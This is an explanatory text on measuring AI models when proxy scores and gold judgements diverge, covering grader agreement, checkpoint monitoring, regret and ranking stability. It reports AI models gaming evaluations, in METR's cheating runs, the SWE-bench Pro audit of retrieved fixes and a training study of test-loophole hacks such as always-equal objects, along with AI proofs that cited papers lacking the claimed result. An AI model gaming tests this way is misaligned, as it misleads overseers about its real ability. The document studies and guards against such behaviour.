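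The raw rate of agreement with experts can make a grader look better than it is. On ProofBench, experts passed only 21.6% of the proofs, so a grader that rejected everything would agree with them 78.4% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore uses kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and would give that grader a score of 0. Three cheap model graders scored between 0.61 and 0.73, with Gemma highest and DeepSeek lowest. Their order was reversed on another set of expert-graded proofs, so choosing a grader by its agreement with experts on one set can itself introduce a selection effect.

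Research mathematics still relies on expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs under random animal names, with two or three referees per proof. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof judged to need minor revisions at most.

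The referees repeatedly found proofs that worked through the routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Both faults are easy to miss on a quick read, which is a reason to ask experts in the exact field. In the third batch, released in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right and a system called ProofCouncil got nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

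### How a run reached its answer

A patch that the model copied from somewhere can still pass the tests and satisfy a maintainer. An auditor has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent did during the run, to discover the copying.

METR (2026) found in June that its estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

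| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is more than 20 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. At 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

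Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut, as does giving zero credit for leaked items. Excluding the cheating runs assumes that they resemble the remaining ones, and here it removed all the data on several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post under its agreement with METR, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

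In June 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, closed a loophole in SWE-bench Pro and reran the test to find out how a model would have done honestly. The benchmark is built from bugs that public projects have already fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how an AI agent read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting, without knowing which runs had passed. The agent concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's version history in 9%.

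Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix in the audit as a failure, Opus 4.8's score would have fallen from 87.1% to about 32%. In the restricted run, it fell only to 73%. If the model still solved every problem it had solved without looking up the fix, it also solved about three quarters of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. Marking a run as a failure because the model took a shortcut can therefore badly understate the model's ability.

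The restricted score is also an imperfect measure of honest ability. The model may have memorized some fixes during training, and blocking the internet removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent, so the 63% figure is less certain than the drop in scores, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with other sellers of coding models, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the audit. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer fell from ninth place to last among the 18 model settings Jain lists, while Opus 4.8 stayed first.

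## How does the link between proxy and gold change across checkpoints?

An expert audit measures mismatch in a finished model. While a model is being trained against a proxy, the mismatch can grow from one checkpoint to the next, and the gold score may eventually start to fall even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model mentioned earlier as the gold judge. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways.

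- In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. This is pure selection, because the language model itself never changes.
- In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely.

They measured the distance from the starting model by KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give it than the starting model was. The KL divergence is the average of this over the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fitted the gold scores well:

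best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The logarithms are natural, and the gold score is the gain over the starting model's average, in standard deviations. The constant a reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b reflects how quickly the returns diminish. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

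The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among only six answers gives about 0.6, and so does choosing among 22,000, because increasing the number beyond 147 makes the chosen answers worse. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5), or 4.48. It then declines more gently. At twice the peak distance, the gold score is still 61% of its maximum, while the best-of-n score is back at zero.

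Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

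Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL distance for one method doesn't help much in choosing one for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

### The limits of a model as gold judge

One test prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. The wrong answer therefore registers as an improvement in the experiment because its gold score is higher than the right answer's.

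The gold model and its proxies were also language models of the same design. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so the results may not transfer to human judges. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate confident nonsense, the gold curve will not fall when the language model learns to produce it. Using several gold judges helps a little. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) repeats its main comparisons with two gold reward models and a separate model judge, and the results point in the same direction each time. But an error that all such models share would still go unnoticed.

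Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but could not describe cleanly how a and b changed. The newer paper derives a limit from a simple argument. A comparison is informative only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. However well a proxy learns from them, choosing by it can't beat picking the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is also why the winner's curse grows so slowly with the size of the pool. The best possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to

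√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence)

By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best possible gain by only about 40% and roughly doubles the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. Training past that point risks over-optimising the proxy. The peak is not fixed by the training method, so a developer who retrains the reward model on more data should expect it to move.

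Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, but log M itself explained 99.0%. The steeply diminishing returns are well supported, but the exact formula is less certain, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. They still used no human labels, and they imitated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training language models.

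*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), another review, argues that because the studies use such different tasks and judges, they support shared ways of failing but not a universal law. A developer can reasonably expect the gold score to rise and then fall, but has to find the turning point by measuring it.

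### Monitoring a training run

The following procedure does this.

1. Before training, set aside a fixed sample of prompts and decide how to grade the answers for gold. Using the same prompts each time means that their difficulty affects every checkpoint alike.
2. At regular intervals, have the current checkpoint answer the prompts, and give each answer both a proxy score and a gold score. The interval will depend on what gold labels cost.
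3. Plot the average gold score against the average proxy score, and join the points in training order.
4. For each interval, divide the change in gold by the change in proxy. If both use the same scale, a slope of 1 means that the whole proxy gain was real, and 0.5 means that half of it was.
5. If the slope keeps falling, read some of the answers to find out what the proxy is rewarding. If it drops clearly below zero, stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

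Suppose the company now trains its model against the script that grades repairs, and sees these scores.

| Checkpoint | Proxy score | Gold score | Slope since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | |
| 2 | 40 | 34 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 50 | 43 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 60 | 51 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 68 | 57 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 74 | 61 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 78 | 63 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 80 | 62 | −0.50 |
| 9 | 82 | 60 | −1.00 |
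| 10 | 84 | 59 | −0.50 |

The slope falls for four intervals in a row before it turns negative, so the company has some warning. If the company ignored the gold scores and released checkpoint 10, its selection regret would be 4 points (63 − 59).

Real scores are noisier than these. If the gold sample has 500 prompts and two checkpoints differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the company could not detect the 1-point drop after checkpoint 7. Even the full 4-point drop is only two standard errors, and luck has probably raised the 63, since it is the highest of ten scores. The slopes are even less certain. When the proxy has risen by only 4 points, a 2-point error in the gold difference shifts the slope by 0.5. Fitting one line through several neighbouring checkpoints is therefore safer than relying on a single interval.

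*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how much gold ratings can change between neighbouring checkpoints. It uses a common gold rating to compare language models optimised against different reward models. At training step 450, the model with the specially trained reward model led the one with an off-the-shelf reward model by 577 to 414. Ten steps later, it trailed by 502 to 542. The trend was clearer over a longer period. Between steps 320 and 460, that model's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings use different scales, so the difference between them is meaningless, but they still moved in opposite directions. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that people would judge the model's quality to have declined.

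Monitoring also uses up the gold sample. If the company releases checkpoint 7 because of its gold score, it needs other prompts to find out how good that checkpoint is.

### A run in which the gold score collapsed

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracks both scores during the training of a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. For example, a program could pass a test by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The gold score came from the complete tests, which the model never trained against.

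The gold pass rate rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%, so inflation was about 74 points by the end. Beigi and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on gold. Hacks first made up at least a quarter of solutions in two consecutive evaluations at about step 164, some 60 steps after the gold pass rate peaked. Between those points, many solutions satisfied the proxy but passed only some of the gold tests, so a developer who watched only for blatant cheating would have missed this stage.

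Beigi and colleagues propose a different early warning. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions clearly passed their threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The gold score had peaked even earlier, but a peak can be recognized only after several lower scores.

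Beigi and colleagues also switched one copy of the model to the gold reward at about step 180. Within 20 steps, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6%. When they restored the faulty proxy 80 steps after the switch, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, versus 164 the first time. So a repaired checkpoint with a good gold score isn't equivalent to one that never learnt to hack. If training is to continue on an imperfect proxy, going back to a checkpoint from before the turn may be safer, but they did not test this.

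The researchers chose a proxy with serious loopholes, so most runs should deteriorate less. But the gold score may fall without rising first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trains a model to answer legal questions, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That drop is only 14 questions, but the decline was clear by the end of training. On a pool of 320 questions, the model now got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Gold scoring should therefore begin in the first few steps.

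### Why a high correlation can hide the turn

A correlation calculated over a whole run can hide the fact that proxy and gold scores moved in opposite directions late in training. In the company's table, the correlation is 0.97 across all ten checkpoints but −0.99 across the last four. The overall figure is high because both scores rose steeply early in training, when the model was learning to repair software at all, and those large shared gains dominate the calculation.

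Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Beigi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between their warning score and the rate of misbehaviour on questions unrelated to coding, but they note that a shared time trend could produce this. They rely instead on the warning score rising about 45 steps before the misbehaviour rate did. That is better evidence, though one trend can start before another without causing it.

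The simplest remedy is to correlate the changes in proxy and gold scores between checkpoints instead of the scores. Another is to correlate the two scores across individual answers within a short stretch of training. *Better Call Reward* does this over about 15,000 scored training answers. The correlation stayed near zero and was often negative while the average proxy reward rose.

A correlation can also be real across a wide pool and almost useless at the top of it. Suppose proxy and gold have a correlation of r across all candidates, and the developer is choosing among a few leaders whose proxy scores have only a fraction u of the full pool's standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is:

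r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Statisticians call this range restriction. The part of the gold score that the proxy predicts shrinks in proportion to u, while the unpredictable part stays the same size. If the overall correlation is 0.9 and the spread is a fifth as large (u = 0.2), the correlation falls to 0.18/√(0.19 + 0.0324), or about 0.38. It is 0.72 with half the spread and 0.20 with a tenth.

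The proxy is just as accurate as before, but the remaining differences between candidates are small compared with its errors. This is usually true of late checkpoints from one run and of the leading entries on a leaderboard. A vendor who cites a correlation of 0.9 across fifty models of every size has shown that the benchmark can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but customers are more likely to need help choosing between models of similar strength.

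### Counting the pairs that the proxy orders correctly

A developer choosing between two checkpoints wants to know how often the one with the higher proxy score is the better one. Decision accuracy measures this as the share of all candidate pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the gold evaluation, so guessing gives 50%. Without ties, it equals (1 + Kendall's tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means 80%. If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 86%, and the correlation of 0.38 among near-tied leaders corresponds to about 62%.

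Decision accuracy contains no more information than tau, but it is much easier to interpret and is easy to calculate for only the pairs that matter. In the company's run, the proxy correctly orders 37 of the 45 pairs, or 82%, but none of the six pairs among the last four checkpoints. Averaging over all pairs hides the turn much as the correlation did, so a developer should report decision accuracy separately for pairs with close proxy scores.

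*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to study the common shortcut of choosing training data by testing it on small models. The study trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The proxy was a small model's benchmark score, and the gold ranking came from the average scores of models with 1 billion parameters. Scores from models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly. None of the eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did better with the same amount of computing.

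The 80% is an average over ten benchmarks, and the results varied greatly between them. Small models predicted the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the large models' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even nearly full-sized experiments did little better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues explain part of this variation by how widely a benchmark separates the 25 collections and how much its scores vary when only the random seed changes.

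*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this explanation. It defines signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. Neither quantity predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy by itself, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. This is the same problem as range restriction, because the signal shrinks when candidates' scores are close together but the noise does not.

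Heineman and colleagues calculate their noise figure from checkpoints that developers already save, so it requires no extra training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, scores on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points, so a 1-point gap between two such models is weak evidence that one is better. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each model's score over its final checkpoints. For the average of 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gains on single benchmarks were mostly smaller, and accuracy fell on a few. In a separate test, smoothing the scores during training made it easier, at almost every stage, to predict which of two unfinished models would end up ahead.

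Both studies use the same benchmark for proxy and gold and change only the size of the model, so their figures don't reflect any mismatch between metrics. The figures are probably optimistic for a company whose script measures something different from what its engineers assess. The pools are also wider than most. Twenty-five different text collections should produce larger differences than neighbouring checkpoints of one run, so 80% would be high for late checkpoints.

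Decision accuracy can also rise because the target has become easier. In *DataDecide*, small models could not predict which data would give large models the best accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. When Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the large models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, the small models' predictions were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers leave open whether this change is justified, and it helps only developers who care about those probabilities.

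Errors in the gold scores push the measured accuracy towards 50%, so pairs whose gold scores are too close to call should be counted separately. Leaving them out makes the proxy look more accurate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one model judge agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs it decided, but on only about 79% when each abstention counted as half an agreement. The pairs are also not independent. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs from only ten gold scores, and an error in one score can affect the results for nine pairs. Decision accuracy, like tau, ignores the size of the gaps, so a developer still needs the selection regret to know how much the mistakes matter.

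## How do you test whether another metric would have picked a different model?

Gold scores for a whole candidate pool are expensive, but a company can cheaply check how much its choice depended on the particular proxy it used. It takes the outputs it has already saved, scores them by other reasonable metrics, and sees whether the same selection rule would have led to a different model. This is a post-selection ablation. (An ablation changes one part of a procedure and keeps the rest fixed, to find out what difference that part made.)

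1. Keep the whole candidate pool and all its outputs, including those of the early losers. A company that deletes the low scorers may delete the model that would have come first under another metric.
2. List the alternative metrics, with a reason for each, before looking at any of their results. Different weights count as different metrics. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, compares an equal average of 11 benchmarks with one that gives the chat benchmarks as a group the same weight as the rest.
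3. Score every candidate again under every metric.
4. Repeat the original selection rule under each metric, including its rule for ties. *RACE* keeps the earliest of the tied checkpoints, while *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) averages the result over all the tied models.
5. Record the winner under each metric, the full ranking, and each winner's regret under every other metric.

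Re-scoring only the candidates that look doubtful can hide differences between metrics. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a similar mistake. Its authors had measured some combinations of prompt and model more than once, and there were two defensible rules for handling the repeats. At first they replaced a single row of their table and concluded that the rules agreed on seven of eight models. When they recalculated the whole table under each rule, four models' results changed and three models changed rank.

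The ablation changes only which candidate is chosen from the existing pool. If the company trained its checkpoints against the script, or used a loop that kept whichever prompts scored better, the proxy has already shaped every candidate. Re-scoring them can't show what the company would have built if it had used another metric from the start.

### A regret table

Suppose the company compares four finished models, P, Q, R and S, on its 500 programming problems. It originally chose between them by the share of repairs that passed the script's tests. It now also measures the share that pass a larger set of tests for the same problems, and the share that a model reviewer accepts.

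| Model | Original tests | Extended tests | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 66 | 52 |
| Q | 78 | 70 | 57 |
| R | 75 | 69 | 61 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Different metrics can rank different models highest. The regret of a choice under another metric is the highest score any model gets on that metric minus the chosen model's score on it.

| Metric used to choose | Model chosen | Regret on original tests | Regret on extended tests | Regret by reviewer |
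|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | P | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Extended tests | Q | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviewer | R | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The company released P, so the top row matters most. By the reviewer's standard, the company gave up 9 points. Had it released Q, it would have given up at most 4 points on any of the three metrics. If the company switches to Q for this reason, it has made a new selection, and Q's scores need a fresh check, as any selected model's do.

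A point on one metric may not be worth the same as a point on another. Normalising the regrets, as described earlier, puts them on a common scale. P's regrets become 0.40 (4/10) and 0.82 (9/11). But normalised regret depends on the worst model in the pool. If S had scored 10 with the reviewer instead of 50, P's normalised regret would fall from 0.82 to 0.18, even though P would be no better a choice.

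A company that sends a shortlist to its engineers can use regret at k, which *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as the best score in the whole pool minus the best score among the k candidates ranked highest by the proxy. The top two models on the original tests are P and Q. The regret for that shortlist is 0 on the extended tests and 4 on the reviewer's scores. Adding R to the shortlist reduces the second figure to 0.

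### Why rank correlation is a poor alarm

Many studies compare metrics by rank correlation alone, which can stay high even when the metrics pick different models. If two metrics rank twenty models identically except for the order of the top two, the company would release a different model depending on which metric it used. Yet the metrics agree on 189 of the 190 pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is (189 − 1)/190, or 0.99.

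Larger changes at the top also have little effect on tau. If the winner under one metric comes last under the other, and the remaining 19 models keep their order, tau is still 0.80. Conversely, tau can be as low as −0.80 when both metrics put the same model first.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, found a similar gap when they varied the test items instead of the metric. They ranked 20 prompts for a small Phi model on five random samples of 200 GSM8K problems. Between pairs of samples, tau averaged 0.77 and Spearman's rho 0.91, but the same prompt came first in only two of the ten pairs. A model that is well ahead can stay first even when the order below it changes. On the 899-item benchmark in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), the leading model stayed first in 94% of random half-samples, although the order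 of the top ten varied, with an average tau of 0.89.

Top-choice agreement is the share of metric pairs with the same winner, so it directly measures whether changing the metric changes the decision. In the company's table, it is zero out of three. A single pool gives only a coarse measure, so averaging over many pools is more informative. The level expected by chance is one divided by the number of candidates.

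Top-choice agreement has the opposite weakness to tau, because it counts a switch between two nearly identical models the same as a switch to a bad one. Du and colleagues found that the instability was mainly among prompts with similar average scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the average score. A report on an ablation should therefore give the regret beside the top-choice agreement and include tau as background.

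The choice of measure can also affect which selection method looks best. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) compares six methods for choosing a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) for a new task. Methods that scored higher on one common ranking metric tended to choose worse models, with a Kendall correlation of −0.83. Six methods is a small sample. The paper's own methods are also designed for low regret, while the older ones are designed for good rankings. That difference probably explains much of the result, and it is also a reason to judge such methods by regret.

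### Separating a metric effect from noise

A change of winner between metrics means little if the winner would also have changed on another sample of problems. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, use "stability" for the effect of the test data on a ranking and "robustness" for the effect of the ranking method. A ranking can be stable without being robust, or robust without being stable. The bootstrap described earlier for leaderboards measures stability, and a small extension of it measures both.

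1. Draw a full-sized resample of the 500 problems, and use the same draw for every model and every metric.
2. Record the winner under each metric.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Compare the winners from different draws. Count how often they differ when both draws use the same metric, and how often they differ when each draw uses a different one.

If the winner changes much more often between metrics than between draws of one metric, the choice of metric itself affects which model wins. The metrics have to be compared on different draws because two identical metrics would always agree on the same draw, however noisy they were.

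Results from a medical competition show how this works. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on RARE25, in which 11 teams built systems to spot early cancerous changes in images of the gullet. The organisers resampled the test images 1,000 times and recorded how often each team came first under three metrics:

- PPV at 90% recall is the share of flagged images that really show disease when the system is set to catch 90% of cases.
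- AUROC is the chance that the system gives a diseased image a higher score than a healthy one.
- AUPRC summarises the share of flagged images that are diseased over all possible settings.

Team IMSY came first in 60.0% of resamples by PPV and 60.4% by AUROC. Team UT came first in 58.0% by AUPRC. For any two metrics, multiplying each team's two first-place shares and adding the products across teams gives the chance that two independent resamples, one ranked by each metric, have the same winner.

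| Metrics used for the two resamples | Chance of the same winner |
|---|---|
| PPV and PPV | 45% |
| AUROC and AUROC | 48% |
| AUPRC and AUPRC | 50% |
| PPV and AUROC | 47% |
| PPV and AUPRC | 17% to 19% |

Switching from PPV to AUROC adds no disagreement beyond what resampling produces, but switching to AUPRC adds a lot. The figures probably understate the noise, because every resample kept all the healthy images and varied only the diseased ones. The resamples also contained one diseased image per 100 healthy ones, to match clinical practice. On the full test set, where disease was far more common, IMSY led by AUPRC too. The disagreement therefore depends on both the metric and how common the disease is.

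*RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) also resamples jointly, comparing 16 systems that turn images of pages into text. Tau between its three text-similarity metrics averaged 0.78, but the top system under one metric was not the top system under either of the others. The paper's significance test doesn't establish whether this difference was noise. The test covers only the rules for matching a system's output to the reference text, and its baseline is the disagreement between similar matching rules, not between resamples.

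When comparing only two models, a simpler test is to count the draws in which one leads under the original metric and the other leads under the alternative. Suppose any two of the company's models differ on a fifth of the problems under each metric, so the standard error of each gap is 2 points. P leads R by 5 points on the original tests and trails by 9 with the reviewer, so the order should reverse in about 99% of draws. P leads Q by only 2 points and trails by 5, so the order should reverse in about 84%. The company can be confident that the metric matters when choosing between P and R, but less confident for P and Q.

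Noise also distorts the regret table. As estimated earlier, luck alone can put the top scorer of four equally good models about 1.3 points above their average. A model picked by an unrelated metric will then appear to have about 1.3 points of regret, even though its true regret is zero. R's 1-point regret on the extended tests is no larger than that.

Luck can also make regret look too small. P came first partly because the original 500 problems suited it, so any other metric applied to the same repairs may also score P somewhat too high. The company can reduce both distortions by splitting the problems at random, as described earlier, but the results will be noisier.

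### What agreement and disagreement mean

Two metrics can disagree because the target has several dimensions, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the proxy is wrong. A repair can fix the fault and still be hard to maintain. The original tests might be the right metric for a customer who needs a fault fixed tonight, and the reviewer's judgment might be the right one for a team that will maintain the code for years. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) gives the example of a model that makes more errors, but with low confidence, which may be preferable in safety-critical work to a more accurate model that is confident when it is wrong. In such cases the company has to decide how much each quality matters, because further testing can't settle that.

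A proxy can also measure accuracy correctly and still be a poor guide to how well a model suits a later use. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) criticises a study in which researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 to label texts because it had the highest F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy. The researchers then used the labels in a regression, a statistical analysis of relationships in the data. The regression's result depends on which texts the model mislabels, but F1 does not capture this. The paper calls the choice arbitrary because the model's lead on F1 was modest.

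Agreement between metrics can be just as hard to interpret. The company's three metrics all use the same 500 problems, so if P has memorised the answers, it may come first on all three. The metrics can also give high scores to the same faulty repairs. If model reviewers and automatic tests both miss a security hole, their agreement is no evidence that the repair is safe.

Some metrics agree because they are nearly the same measurement. Two common scores for medical images compare the area a system marks with the area an expert marks. IoU (J) divides the overlap by the total area that either marked, and the Dice score equals 2J/(1 + J), so the two rank systems identically on a single image. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns that using both adds no information. It also cites an analysis of 138 competitions, three of which had unknowingly used two versions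 of the same metric in their rankings. An ablation should therefore use alternative metrics that are likely to fail in different ways.

The ablation can't replace a gold evaluation in either case, but it can reduce the work one takes. When the winners differ, engineers can evaluate P, Q and R first, and they can learn most from problems where the metrics disagree. Leaving S out is risky because all three metrics may have underrated it.

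### Choosing the alternative metric after seeing the results

Someone who dislikes the company's choice can keep trying metrics until another model comes first. If four models are equally good and the metrics are independent, R has a one in four chance of ranking first on each metric. Its chance of ranking first on at least one is 58% with three metrics and 94% with ten. Real metrics are correlated, so the chances are lower, but one favourable metric found by searching is still weak evidence for R. The company can defend its original choice in the same way, by reporting only the metrics on which P wins.

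There are often many other metrics to try. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, counted 97 metrics in 150 competitions and found no justification for the ones used in 77% of the tasks. In one case, switching to a variant of the same metric moved the last-placed algorithm to first.

The company can specify the test in advance. Before re-scoring, it writes down its metrics, its rule for ties and the regret that would make it reconsider, and stores the document where nobody can change it unnoticed. Any metric added later goes in a separate table and is labeled as a later addition. This prevents a hidden search, but as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out, a preregistered analysis still covers only one combination of the choices the researchers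 could have made.

A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under every plausible set of choices. Steegen and colleagues introduced it in psychology in 2016 to show how much a result depends on how researchers prepare their data. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) extends it to evaluation choices, partly to prevent "fairness hacking", in which developers look for a measure that makes their model seem fair.

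Suppose the company has three metrics, two ways to treat runs that timed out (as failures or as missing), and two ways to average (weighting every problem equally or every code repository equally). Combining these gives 12 analyses. If P comes first in three, Q in six and R in three, the choice of P depends on a narrow set of decisions. But these counts don't give the probability that each model is best. The 12 analyses reuse the same outputs, and adding a close copy of the original tests would give P more wins without adding any evidence.

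The company can find out which decision matters by changing one at a time and counting how often the winner changes. When there are many more analyses, researchers often fit a regression that predicts the results from the decisions. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that this can misjudge a decision's importance if the regression fits badly. Running every analysis can take too much compute when the decisions include how to train the models, so *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) runs a selection of them and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. Re-scoring saved outputs usually takes so little compute that the company can run every analysis.

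What the analyst leaves out can still bias a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* asks researchers to justify every exclusion openly, and finds that many decisions were software defaults that nobody had mentioned. The company's time limit could be one of these defaults. The company can change how it counts timed-out runs using only the saved results, but it would have to run the models again to test a longer limit.

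## How often do model rankings change when the measurement changes?

Researchers have tested rankings of 10 to 64 models, both by re-scoring saved outputs and by running the models again. How much the order changes depends heavily on what they vary.

### Changing the metric

Afolabi and Lee ranked their 16 page-reading systems on the 1,355 pages of the OmniDocBench benchmark, changing one part of the measurement at a time. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings, averaged where they compared several versions. At a tau of 0.8, about 10% of pairs of systems are in opposite orders in the two rankings, and at 0.3, about 35% are.

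| What changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Scans instead of digital copies of the same pages | 0.80 |
| Metric | 0.78 |
| Format of the reference text, comparing whole pages | 0.77 |
| Page layout | 0.49 |
| Type of document | 0.48 |
| Format of the reference text, comparing segments | 0.30 or 0.40, depending on the matching method |

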